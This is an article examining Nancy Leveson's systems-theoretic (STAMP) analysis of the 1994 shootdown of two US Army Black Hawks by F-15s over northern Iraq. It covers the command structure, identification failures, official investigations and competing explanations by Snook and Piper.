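# Nancy Leveson's STAMP analysis of the 1994 Black Hawk friendly-fire accident

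## The shootdown and the first explanations of it, 1994 to 2001

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later used the accident to try out STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her new model for explaining accidents. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to enforce the conditions that keep a system safe, whereas older models treat it as a chain of failures and errors. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, a 2002 paper by Leveson, Allen and Storey, gives a short STAMP analysis of the shootdown, and the full one fills a chapter of Leveson's 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. By 2002 there were already several conflicting explanations of the shootdown.

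### The operation and its chain of command

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991, when the United States and twelve other countries brought relief to Kurds who had fled the Iraqi army after a failed revolt. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel and Iraqi troops from a smaller security zone on the ground. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a General Accounting Office (GAO) review written for Congress, describes the Air Force and the Army flying over the same area. Air Force fighters patrolled the no-fly zone with the help of an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked and directed other aircraft. Army Black Hawks carried supplies and officials to Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and on to Kurdish villages.

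| Party | Answered to |
|---|---|
| Task force commander, an Air Force general at Incirlik air base in Turkey | The US Commander in Chief, Europe |
| Air component (Combined Forces Air Component), which ran the fighters and the AWACS | The task force commander |
| Army coordination centre (Military Coordination Center) at Zakhu | The task force commander |
| Black Hawk pilots | The Army coordination centre for their missions, the air component for their movements in the air |
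| F-15 pilots | The air component; in flight, the wingman also took orders from the lead pilot |
| AWACS mission crew | Their mission crew commander on board, and through him the air component |
| Airborne Command Element (ACE), an officer aboard the AWACS | The air component's director of operations, through a mission director on the ground |

The ACE was responsible for making sure pilots followed the rules of engagement, the steps they had to complete before firing. The ACE also had the authority to call off an attack. The three most important AWACS crew members below the ACE's level were the enroute controller, who handled aircraft on their way to and from the no-fly zone, another controller, who handled those inside it, and the senior director, who supervised both.

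### From Zakhu to the missiles

The helicopter pilots reported to the AWACS at 9.21 local time as they crossed into the no-fly zone, and landed at Zakhu a few minutes later. They stayed on the enroute radio frequency and kept the identification code for flights outside the zone. Both were habits that had causes higher up in the command. At 9.54 the pilots told the enroute controller that they were leaving for Irbil, a town much deeper in Iraq. Their passengers included British, French and Turkish officers and several Kurdish representatives.

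Shortly after 10.10 the helicopters flew among mountains, and their radar returns faded from the AWACS screens. The computer kept moving their symbol along the last known course. A surveillance officer placed a large arrow on the senior director's screen where the helicopters had last appeared. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after sixty seconds.

The two F-15s entered the zone at 10.20 to "sanitise" it, which meant searching it for hostile aircraft before the day's other flights came in. The lead pilot had asked the ACE for news five minutes earlier and was told there was none. About a minute after the fighters entered, the AWACS crew removed the helicopters' symbol from the screens.

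At 10.22 the lead pilot reported a low, slow radar contact about forty nautical miles away. The controller for the no-fly zone answered "Clean there", meaning that he had no radar returns at that spot. The pilot reported the contact again at about half the distance and was told "Hits there". By now the AWACS was picking up the helicopters' own identification signals from the same place, more and more often. Nobody told the pilots that the contact might be friendly. Leveson and colleagues attribute the second answer to the enroute controller. The investigation board's timeline attributes it to the controller for the no-fly zone, and is probably right, because the board's legal adviser also described the conversation as one between that controller and the pilots.

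The rules of engagement now required a visual identification. The lead pilot dropped down, flew past the helicopters and called "Tally two Hinds". He later told GAO that his look had lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". The Hind is a Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq flew. It carries weapons on stub wings, and the Black Hawks that day had external fuel tanks in much the same position. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman, who had seen the helicopters from farther away and for even less time, called "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later maintained that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging. At about 10.30, seven or eight minutes after the first radar contact, each pilot fired one missile and destroyed a helicopter.

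### The identification equipment

All the aircraft carried Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment. One aircraft sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the other replies with a code. A valid reply shows on the first pilot's display. The fighters could query in four modes. Mode I is a general signal with 32 possible codes, and the operation used one code inside the no-fly zone and another outside it. Mode IV is encrypted and gives much more certainty, but it works only if both aircraft carry compatible codes.

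The lead pilot tried Mode I and got no reply. On Mode IV he got a friendly reply for about a second, then none on later attempts. The wingman's single Mode IV query also went unanswered.

Major General James Andrus, president of the Air Force's investigation board, attributed the Mode I failure to the helicopters using the wrong code. GAO rejected this explanation. An Air Force task force had analyzed the settings the lead pilot described in his testimony and found that, on some of his attempts, the display should have shown any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving both types of reply from the helicopters at the time.

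For Mode IV there is still no explanation. In the opinion that GAO reprinted, Andrus listed a wrong switch setting, faulty processing in the fighters, wrongly loaded codes in the helicopters, two replies garbling each other, and mountains in the way. The Army's commander in Europe objected that nothing in the evidence supported the wrongly loaded codes. Tests a few days later found nothing wrong with the lead pilot's equipment. The wingman's could not display Mode IV test signals, though a later laboratory examination found no fault that would have affected it. The crash had destroyed one helicopter's transponder completely and the other's in part. The lead pilot's own account had shifted too: on the day he reported a positive Mode IV reply, and nine days later he described it as an "anomaly" of one second. (The 2002 paper muddles the two modes, and applies to Mode IV the finding that GAO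 reported for Mode I.)

### The chain of events and where it starts

Told in this order, the accident fits what safety engineers call an event-chain model, which explains an accident as a sequence of failures and errors, each leading to the next. In *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, Qureshi (2008) traces the idea to the domino theory that Herbert Heinrich proposed in the 1940s, and says that most standard engineering methods, such as fault tree analysis, are based on it. He accepts that such models work well for accidents caused by component failures and human errors in fairly simple systems.

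If the chain of events starts at Zakhu, the blame falls on two pilots who fired on friendly aircraft in clear weather after looking at them for a few seconds, and on an AWACS crew that had the helicopters' signals on its screens and did not intervene. Leveson later objected that such a chain explains very little about why each event occurred. The chain-of-events model also doesn't specify where a chain must start, and the first official account started it with events far from the cockpit.

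Andrus's board took evidence from 137 witnesses in six weeks. His opinion, dated 27 May 1994, blamed "a chain of events which began with the breakdown of clear guidance" from the task force to the organisations under it. The air component and the Army coordination centre did not understand their respective responsibilities, so nobody fitted the helicopter flights into the rest of the air operation. The daily flight order gave little detail about them. Training had oversimplified the rules of engagement (ROE). The AWACS mission crew commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The chain ended with the lead pilot's misidentification of the helicopters and the wingman's failure to say that he had not identified them himself. Andrus wrote that the lead pilot had fired while "acting within the specified ROE".

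Public accounts left out much of this. The day after the report's release, The Independent described a catastrophic series of blunders, all "human error". The Air Force's own explanation also narrowed. In September 1994, a special task force of more than 120 people concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger Air Force problem. It named two breakdowns in crew performance: the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified their target.

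### GAO's corrections

Families of the dead complained that the board had been too lenient with the pilots, and after a hearing in August 1995 Congress asked GAO to review the investigation. GAO interviewed more than 160 people and found three faults in the board's report. One was the mistake about Mode I. The board had also not discussed the F-15 pilots' failure to follow a standing order, which required pilots to tell the ACE when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. Finally, the board had repeated testimony that the ACE "had no decision-making authority", although better-placed witnesses had told the board the opposite.

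GAO also looked into discipline, which the board had not examined. About a week before the shootdown, an ACE had ordered F-15 pilots to break off from an Iraqi aircraft, and they at first ignored him. That evening several of them asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations then told the F-15 unit's representative that the ACE's word was final. The task force commander suspected that the F-15 pilots had hurried on 14 April out of rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had the operation's only previous kill and were due in the zone ten to fifteen minutes later. There was no tactical reason to rush. According to the mission director, the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled, and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel.

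The motive is one commander's opinion, and the lead pilot gave GAO other reasons for keeping his pass short, including the danger of ground fire. The evidence that the ACE received no report is much stronger. Even so, GAO did not think its findings overturned Andrus's chain of events, and doubted that anyone could tell whether a call to the ACE would have changed the outcome. The ACE had followed the intercept on the radio, and testified that he did not step in because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to attacking.

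### The legal outcome

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. It charged five people aboard the AWACS, including the ACE, with dereliction of duty, and charged the wingman with dereliction and negligent homicide.

In both cases, the examining officer treated another event in the chain as reducing the responsibility of the accused. The officer who examined the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The officer who examined the wingman asked whether the lead pilot had announced the attack before or after the wingman's "Tally two". He decided that the announcement had probably come first, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself, and he recommended dropping the charges.

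Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial. He was charged with dereliction of duty (the 2002 paper wrongly says negligent homicide) and acquitted in June 1995. Most of the others, including both pilots, received letters of reprimand or milder notes. That August the Air Force's chief of staff decided that some personnel files did not show how badly the people involved had performed. He disqualified the two pilots from flying duties for three years and barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

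GAO reported that "over 130 separate mistakes" contributed to the shootdown, but did not list them. Its source was an unnamed official of Air Combat Command, the Air Force command that dealt with the AWACS crew. Leveson and colleagues repeated the figure in 2002 and credited it to that official. In her 2011 book, Leveson credited it to the accident investigation instead and called the mistakes "factors". The figure is best read as an insider's count that outsiders cannot check.

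### Two books

Scott Snook, an Army officer, turned his doctoral dissertation on the accident into *Friendly Fire* (2000). He asked why the pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, why the AWACS crew kept quiet, and why the task force never integrated the helicopters. His answers range from psychology to organisation. The pilots expected enemies and interpreted what they heard and saw accordingly. They had also drilled fast defensive reactions until they were almost automatic. On the AWACS, a broken computer terminal had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side, though Leveson disputes the importance of this.

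Snook's best-known idea is "practical drift", in which what people do slowly moves away from what the written rules require. Planners write the rules for an operation in which all the units depend on each other. Day to day, the units mostly work apart and the rules take time with no apparent benefit, so each unit adjusts them to its own job. This does no harm while the units rarely work together. When they do depend on each other, each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. For example, the standing order required fighters to enter the no-fly zone before any other aircraft, but the Army's helicopters routinely flew to Zakhu before them, and the fighter pilots had not been told.

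On this account there was nobody to convict, and Qureshi, citing Snook, writes that after all the investigations "no culprit emerged". Joan Piper, whose daughter Laura, a 25-year-old Air Force lieutenant, died in one of the helicopters, did not accept that. Her book *Chain of Events* (2001), which the 2002 paper wrongly attributes to Laura, takes its title from Andrus's phrase, and in the subtitle she accuses the government of a cover-up. GAO had found no evidence that commanders improperly influenced the investigations. But the Defense Department had refused to let it interview the officers who decided on the charges, so GAO could neither confirm nor rule out that part of her accusation.

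Piper also recorded a problem that can't be explained by two reckless pilots or an inattentive AWACS crew. According to Leveson and colleagues, who cite her book, helicopter pilots testified that they had complained in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, that fighters were locking their radars onto the Black Hawks far too often. They had urgently asked for a way to talk to the fighters by radio, but the new radios arrived only after the accident.

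## Leveson's control model and its first use on the shootdown, 2002 to 2004

Leveson introduced her model at a system safety conference in Denver in 2002. She and her colleagues also wrote a companion paper on the shootdown, but they had room for only part of their analysis and referred readers to a book that Leveson was still writing. In 2004 Leveson published a longer statement of the model, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, in the journal *Safety Science*. It discusses the shootdown only briefly, as an illustration of two kinds of poor coordination and as one of the cases on which she had informally tried out STAMP. The others were the loss of a Milstar satellite and an outbreak of E. coli in the water supply of Walkerton, Canada.

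### The case against event chains

Investigators who work backwards from an accident can always add an earlier event, so the "root cause" they name depends on where they choose to stop. Leveson points out that those looking for someone to blame often stop at a suitable person. One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. A maintenance worker had left out a disk while washing pipes. But the company had already done away with refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff, and Leveson argues that some other slip would have caused an accident if this one had not. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar leak the year before, with much milder results, makes it plausible.

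Analysts also choose how to link events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Nobody disputes two of the events before the crash. The pilot asked for clearance to take the approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo, and then typed R instead of the correct entry, ROZO, into the flight management system, a computer that helped the crew navigate. In the computer, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

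Leveson lists seven possible explanations of how the request led to the wrong entry. In two of them, the crew was in a hurry to descend, and the captain either entered the beacon without having the other pilot verify it or changed course without checking the effect on the flight path. Two more concern the equipment: the printed chart identified Rozo as R but the computer did not, and the computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The other three are that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, that the company supplying both the charts and the computer's database had not told airlines how the two differed, and that no worldwide standard covered such databases.

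Any one of the seven completes the chain logically, and the choice may depend more on who is investigating than on the accident. But the seven are compatible, and an investigator could include them all in a branching chain. Andrus did something similar when he began his chain with unclear guidance from the task force. Cali therefore suggests that event chains give an investigator no particular reason to look for organisational causes, but it is weak evidence that chains must leave those causes out.

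Gradual change is even harder to fit into a chain of events. Workers seldom follow written instructions exactly, and production can break down when they do so on purpose, as in a work-to-rule. Investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule after an accident, and Leveson is not surprised that they blame operators for 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. The same rule-breaking may have been normal for years, with no single event marking when it became dangerous.

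### Safety as a control problem

Some accidents happen even though every part works as intended. In a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It therefore held the water at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

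Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in. Keeping the whole system safe requires limits on how the parts behave together, which Leveson calls safety constraints. In the reactor, water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst began to flow, so the software should always have opened the water valve first.

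An analyst using STAMP identifies the constraints that a system violated and then asks why nothing enforced them. The analysis still includes component failures, but the analyst also has to explain why the components failed and why the system could not handle the failures.

Enforcing a constraint is a form of control, and Leveson took the requirements for control from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby. There are four, and the AWACS crew can illustrate them:

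- The controller needs a goal, such as keeping fighters from attacking friendly aircraft.
- The controller must be able to affect the system. The crew could do so by radio.
- The controller needs a model of the system, here a picture of which aircraft are in the area, where they are and where they may go next.
- The controller must be able to find out what state the system is in. The crew had radar, IFF replies and the pilots' own reports.

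The third item is what Leveson calls a process model. A thermostat's may contain one or two variables, while an air traffic controller has to keep a large, changing model in mind. A process model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or misread. At Cali, the cockpit display left out beacons the aircraft had already passed, which helped keep the crew from realising that the one they wanted was behind them. Leveson thinks mismatches between process models and reality are the most common source of accidents in which a system's parts interact badly.

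She sorts the possible flaws in control into three classes:

| Class of flaw | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| The controller does not enforce the constraint | Nobody has identified the hazard; the controller's procedure is unsuitable; the process model is wrong; several controllers fail to coordinate |
| The control action goes astray | An order does not get through, or the person or machine receiving it does not carry it out properly |
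| Feedback is inadequate | The designers provided none, the channel fails, the information comes too late, or the instrument is wrong |

The same analysis applies to organisations. In a safety control structure, each level imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback on how well those constraints are working. Leveson's general model of this structure has the US Congress at the top and a physical process at the bottom, with one hierarchy for designing a system and another for operating it. The shootdown analysis is mostly about operation.

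### What Leveson took from Rasmussen and Leplat

Much of Leveson's model came from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He had argued that organisations under pressure to cut costs and effort drift towards the limits of safe behaviour, until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident. He and Inge Svedung also drew a hierarchy of control running from government down to hazardous work. But they still used event chains to describe what happened within and between the levels, and they concentrated on what follows after control of a hazard is lost. Leveson extended the idea of control down to the machinery, added the hierarchy for design, and put more emphasis on preventing hazards.

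Leveson took the idea of asynchronous evolution from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. It occurs when one part of a system changes and the others do not change to match. For instance, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept Ariane 4's inertial reference system software, and was lost on its first flight.

Leplat also thought that accidents were most likely in boundary areas, where two controllers' processes meet, and in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process. Transport workers at one steelworks had a signal that showed them the state of the blast furnace. When the signal stopped working, the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. Leplat found that 67 per cent of the steel industry's technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these made up a small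 share of all areas.

Leveson gives one example of each kind from the shootdown. The helicopters normally flew in a boundary area just inside the no-fly zone, where the procedures for handling aircraft were vague. An Army base controlled their flights and an Air Force base controlled the operation's other aircraft, with no common commander until far up the hierarchy. Her example of an overlap area is from the AWACS, where the surveillance officer and a controller had different ideas of who was tracking what.

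### From the Joint Chiefs to the aircraft

Leveson and colleagues drew the safety control structure with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, at the top. Each level had its own constraints, but all were meant to prevent the same hazard, that somebody would mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and shoot at it. The table gives one constraint for each level. Those for the two highest levels come from Leveson's 2011 chapter because the 2002 paper gives none for them.

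| Level | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Their guidelines for the rules of engagement must be good enough to prevent friendly fire in any situation |
| US Commander in Chief, Europe | He must review the task force's plans and see that they keep up with changes in the mission |
| Task force commander | He must monitor whether units follow the rules and whether local habits have become unsafe |
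| Air component and Army coordination centre | Their procedures for the no-fly zone must be consistent with each other |
| ACE | He must make sure that pilots follow the rules of engagement |
| AWACS mission crew | They must track all aircraft in the no-fly zone and warn fighters that are targeting a friendly one |
| Pilots | They must know who is in the no-fly zone and whether those aircraft should be there |
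| Aircraft and weapons | They must not fire on friendly aircraft |

The analysis starts at the lowest level. At each level, the analyst lists the control actions that were missing or wrong and uses the classes of flaw to explain them. The explanation usually leads to the level above.

### How the AWACS crew lost the helicopters

On 14 April the AWACS controllers were working together for the first time. All but the surveillance officer were on the first day of a tour of about thirty days. Before deploying, they had done one simulator session instead of the required two, with some of the crew absent. The simulation used old maps and rules of engagement, and its list of friendly aircraft left out the Black Hawks. The controller for the no-fly zone had qualified two months earlier and had never done that job. Air Force guidance at the time recommended giving it to the least experienced controller.

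The enroute controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to the controller for the no-fly zone when they entered it. By habit, crews did not do this with helicopters. Most helicopter flights went only to Zakhu, and controllers later testified that it did not seem worth switching them over for a few minutes. The habit was safe only while the helicopters stayed near the border. Leveson and colleagues regard it as the kind of drift that Rasmussen described, close to what Snook called practical drift. Their account is not quite consistent, because they also write that nobody had ever set up a handover procedure for helicopters. If so, the crews were improvising without a rule rather than drifting away from one.

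The helicopter pilots reported that they were going further, but they used the code name "Lima" for Irbil. The enroute controller did not know which town that was and did not look it up, so in his process model the helicopters were still close to the border when they were deep inside Iraq. After the shootdown he searched for the card that explained the code names and found it in the surveillance section of the aircraft. At the senior director's court-martial, the defence could not find one AWACS crew member at the crews' home base in Oklahoma who had ever used the code names.

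The surveillance officer testified that her section was responsible for the area south of the 36th parallel, and that the controllers tracked and identified everything north of it. The controllers thought that surveillance identified unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the controllers' view, since they required surveillance to track unknown aircraft throughout the no-fly zone. In 2004 Leveson reported as fact that each side held these beliefs. In 2002 she and her colleagues had been more careful, and warned that the threat of court-martial made it impossible to tell exactly what had gone wrong. Their caution was justified, because the surveillance officer had herself acted on aircraft north of the parallel. She put the arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the lost helicopters, then adjusted the radar to pick up slow-moving objects.

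Nobody responded to the arrow, and a few minutes later the crew removed the helicopters' symbol, the last visible reminder that friendly helicopters were in the area. The senior director said at his court-martial that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed because the symbol was no longer attached to a radar signal. He also said that the AWACS was sending its picture to commanders on the ground, and the crew did not want to show them a position that might be false. Leveson thought that understanding the crew's actions required examining the design of the displays, which the accident investigation did not do.

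Two instructors were on board because experienced staff accompanied new crews on their first flight. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and took a nap. In 2002 Leveson and colleagues wrote that the instructors did not appear to be doing their job. By 2011 Leveson was less sure that this had mattered, because much of what the crew did wrong was established practice. The sleeping instructor testified that he was there only to answer questions. Another witness recalled how he had briefed the crew on helicopters in the no-fly zone: "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

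Almost everyone could therefore assume that the helicopters were someone else's concern, or no one's. The controller for the no-fly zone had never spoken to them and did not know they were in his area. The enroute controller knew about them but was wrong about where they were. The controllers understood unidentified signals to be surveillance's responsibility, but the surveillance officer said the controllers were responsible for the north. The senior director thought the helicopters had landed. The mission crew commander testified that no one was specifically assigned to monitor them and that the crew did not think their orders covered helicopters.

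Confusion over duties explains how the crew lost track of the helicopters better than it explains the last few minutes. The letter H, which marked helicopters, reappeared on the senior director's screen shortly before the attack. The enroute controller marked the returning signals as unknown and tried to identify them by IFF. The confusion may have slowed them down, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody told the F-15 pilots that there were friendly helicopters in the area. Anyone facing charges would also have had a reason to say they had believed someone else was responsible.

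### The dispute with Snook

Snook kept the causal chain and explained its critical links one at a time. To explain why the two controllers did not share information about the helicopters, he pointed to the broken console that had separated them. The enroute controller had moved to a spare seat behind the senior director.

Leveson and colleagues object, convincingly, that enroute controllers normally kept the helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side, so a working console would not have led to a handover. They add that the enroute controller did not know how deep in the no-fly zone the helicopters were, and from this Leveson concluded in 2011 that he could not have told his colleague. This argument is weaker, because he did know that two Black Hawks had entered the no-fly zone, and his colleague needed little more than that to suspect that the F-15s had found friendly aircraft.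 Leveson and colleagues concede that the two might have talked more in their usual seats, though nobody can say whether they would have talked about the helicopters.

Snook also cited court testimony on why the AWACS crew never told the helicopter pilots that they were using the wrong identification code. Crews tried to say as little as possible on the radio, they thought the pilots should know what they were doing, and they knew pilots disliked being told. In 2011 Leveson dismissed all of this as rationalisation by people who faced possible jail terms. The controllers acknowledged that the helicopters had been using the wrong code for months, which left plenty of time to raise it on the ground.

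Leveson changed her mind about whether the crew's lack of joint training explained the poor coordination. In 2002 Leveson and colleagues offered it as "one possible explanation", alongside the separate commands for helicopters and fighters. In 2011 she attributed the idea to Snook and called it not very convincing, because experienced controllers and even the instructors were just as confused about who was responsible for helicopters. A crew that had trained together might have practised the same habits. She thought it more plausible that the level above had never given the crews proper guidance or divided up the work.

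Her new explanation depends on what the crews' written instructions contained, but accounts of them conflict. Snook found no explicit procedures for controlling helicopters. Piper quotes an AWACS manual that made helicopters a "high interest track" and required crews to record the helicopters' positions every two minutes over Iraq. The public parts of the accident report do not mention such a log, and Leveson left the question open. If Piper is right, the crews had at least one clear instruction about helicopters, and their commanders either did not know the crews were ignoring it or did not mind.

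## The full analysis of 2011, from the cockpit to the command

In chapter 5 of *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson analyzes every level, from the aircraft up to the task force commander. She draws on the investigation board's report, the GAO review, and the books by Snook and Piper. Much of this material is testimony from people who faced possible prosecution. Some important facts appear only in Piper's book, and Piper learned them by attending the public hearings and the court-martial.

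### Incompatible radios

The Black Hawk and F-15 pilots could not hear each other. They were on different frequencies, but a shared frequency would not have been enough. The F-15s had HAVE QUICK II radios, which resist jamming by changing frequency many times a second. One helicopter had an older version that was incompatible with them. The other had the right version, but the air component had refused to give the Army the necessary cryptographic support because some Army helicopters lacked HAVE QUICK II radios. Leveson treats this as asynchronous evolution because the Air Force had modernised its radios and the Army had only partly followed.

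The F-15 pilots could still have switched to an ordinary radio mode. The standing order required this when certain types of aircraft without the new radios were in the no-fly zone, but the Black Hawk was not on the list.

The pilots' radios would have kept them from talking even on the same frequency. Leveson argues that an investigator who wants to prevent another accident, and not only assign blame, still has to explain why they were on different frequencies. Otherwise, pilots with new radios could still be unable to talk to each other.

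### What the F-15 pilots expected to find

The F-15 pilots had many reasons to think that they were the first coalition aircraft in the no-fly zone that morning:

- Under the standing order, no coalition aircraft could enter before fighters had searched the zone.
- The daily flowsheet, a timeline that pilots carried on their knees, showed the F-15s as the first mission and no helicopters at all.
- At the morning briefing, nobody mentioned any helicopter flights beyond those on paper.
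- The sheet of last-minute changes contained nothing about Black Hawks.
- After starting his engines, the lead pilot called the mission director, who had nothing new for him. The ACE gave the same answer just before the fighters entered the zone.
- When the lead pilot reported his arrival, the AWACS crew did not give him the usual "picture" of aircraft in the area.
- The controllers answered his reports of a radar contact with "Clean there" and "Hits there". For an aircraft they had identified as friendly, they would have said "Paint there".
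- His IFF queries brought no lasting friendly reply.

Leveson suggests that the pilots may have believed what others told them. People try to fit new information into what they already believe and find reasons to discount what does not fit. The longer they have held a belief, and the more sources have supported it, the harder it is to change, especially when the contrary evidence is ambiguous.

This is plausible, but she overstates it when she writes that almost everyone had repeatedly told the pilots there were no friendly helicopters. Nobody on her list told them that, and most of the items are omissions. The daily tasking order, which set out the day's flights, included Black Hawk flights into the zone, with departure times "as required". The officer who ran the squadrons' weekly meetings also testified that he had warned the pilots every week that an unidentified helicopter was probably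 American, Turkish or from the United Nations. "It is better to miss a shot than be wrong," he said. So the pilots had reason to check, even though they also had good reason to be surprised by a friendly helicopter.

The fighter pilots' training had prepared them badly to identify helicopters by sight. In their last recognition training before the accident, only 5 per cent of the slides showed helicopters. The Army had supplied the photographs of its own helicopters, taken from the ground, whereas a fighter pilot would see them from above and behind. None showed a Black Hawk with external fuel tanks. Nor had anyone taught the pilots that Iraqi Hinds were light brown and tan, while Black Hawks were dark green. The wingman was credited with the only confirmed kill of a Hind in the Gulf War, but he had fired from beyond visual range and never saw the helicopter.

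### The visual pass and the decision to fire

The lead pilot passed the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above them. He looked at them for three to four seconds, during which he covered roughly half a mile. He was also making a radio call, pulling out a guide to helicopter silhouettes and trying to avoid the mountains. He testified that he got "three quick interrupted glances of less than 1.25 seconds each".

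The investigation board had other pilots repeat the encounter with F-15s and Black Hawks. These pilots could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each one. This makes an honest mistake by the accident pilots more likely, but it also means that they had not seen enough to justify firing. Leveson concludes that passes like the ones they described could not have satisfied the rules of engagement. The re-enactment depended on the accident pilots' descriptions because there was no cockpit video. The lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his recorder and to tell his wingman to do the same.

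Leveson does not excuse the pilots. The lead pilot did not make a second pass, and he assumed Hinds must be Iraqi although Syria and Turkey also flew them. The rules required him to consider whether the helicopters might be lost, in distress, on a medical flight or carrying defectors, but he did not. He also did not consult the ACE or wait for a clear answer from his wingman. The wingman looked for only two to three seconds and continued the attack without having identified anything. He first told investigators that he had identified the helicopters as neither friendly nor hostile. Six months later, at the hearing on his own charges, he testified, "I could identify them as Hinds." Leveson sees no way to decide which statement is true.

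Leveson is firmest about the pilots' haste. The helicopters had flown less than fourteen miles since the first radar contact and were heading away from the security zone. Even real Hinds would have been little danger to an F-15, which one expert quoted by Snook said would have to be parked almost stationary in front of the Hind. Leveson concludes that there was no emergency that would have allowed the pilots to act on their own. She does not claim to know why they hurried, and she distrusts their explanations.

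The rules of engagement were secret, and the relevant part of the board's report is censored, so Leveson cannot show exactly which rules the pilots broke. Briefings had also simplified the rules, and some pilots did not know that they had to allow for defectors or lost aircraft. This is a weak excuse for bypassing the ACE, since the F-15 unit had received a reminder about him only a week earlier.

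Piper's account is the only source for two more of her charges. Piper quotes the task force commander's testimony that fighters needed his approval to fly below 10,000 feet, and that the F-15s had left the AWACS exposed while they dealt with the helicopters. The altitude limit is hard to reconcile with the duty to identify aircraft by sight, because helicopters were supposed to stay below 400 feet. If the limit applied to intercepts, the pilots would have needed permission before going down to look. Nobody investigated whether they knew about the limit.

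### The officer who expected to be asked

The ACE had flown 125 combat missions, but he testified about the AWACS radar screen in front of him, "I have no idea what those little blips mean." He assumed the helicopters had landed in the security zone and thought the AWACS tracked them "only as a courtesy".

He also expected the pilots to ask him before they fired. He said that during his four months in the job, fighter pilots investigating an aircraft had asked the ACE for help, and he and the AWACS crew had then tried to find out whose it was. But a representative of the investigation board told GAO that it "may not have been common practice" for pilots to contact the ACE, in which case he was relying on a safeguard that pilots often skipped.

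When the lead pilot announced that he was "engaged", he meant he was attacking. The ACE had served on F-111 bombers and, according to his testimony in Piper's book, took the word to mean that the pilots were going down for a closer look. He said he learned its actual meaning only on the morning he testified. His explanation does not fit the rest of the call very well, because the lead pilot had also reported sighting two Hinds, which suggests that the closer look was over. The ACE was among those charged with dereliction of duty, so he had a strong reason to describe the misunderstanding as innocent.

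Leveson describes the problem as an unusual time lag, in which the pilots acted faster than the ACE and the mission director could give them instructions. That is true of the final attack. But the ACE had been listening since the first radar contact, and while he waited for a question that never came, he could have asked the pilots what they were doing.

### How the flight plan missed the air component

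The Air Force planned its flights weeks ahead, but the Army's missions changed from day to day, and helicopter crews often learned their destination only after they reached Zakhu. This usually made it hard to put useful details into the daily tasking order. For the flight on 14 April, however, the Army had sent details earlier than usual, through the joint operations and intelligence centre at Incirlik, which handled communications for the task force.

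| Date | What the Army coordination centre sent | Where the information went |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | A weekly schedule showing a flight of two helicopters on 14 April | It reached the air component |
| 12 April | A request to fly beyond the security zone to Irbil and another town, Salah ad Din | The task force commander approved it the next day; the approval went back to the Army but apparently not to the people who wrote the tasking order |
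| 13 April, late afternoon | A call giving take-off at 8.20 and entry into the no-fly zone at 9.25, with no route beyond Zakhu | It came too late for that day's staff meetings |
| 13 April, evening | A situation report and an updated schedule that named both towns | The operations and intelligence centre did not pass them to the air component |

The request therefore reached the task force commander, but his decision was not passed on to the air component's schedulers, the mission director or the ACE. This is one of the best-supported parts of Leveson's analysis, because nearly all of it comes from the board's report.

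F-16s often flew low enough to meet helicopters, so their staff asked the operations and intelligence centre for the helicopter schedules, collected them and read them out at the daily briefing. The F-15 squadron was across the street, but its planners did not ask for the schedules because F-15s normally flew high. Each squadron's choice made sense for its usual work, and no procedure required anyone to send the schedules to both.

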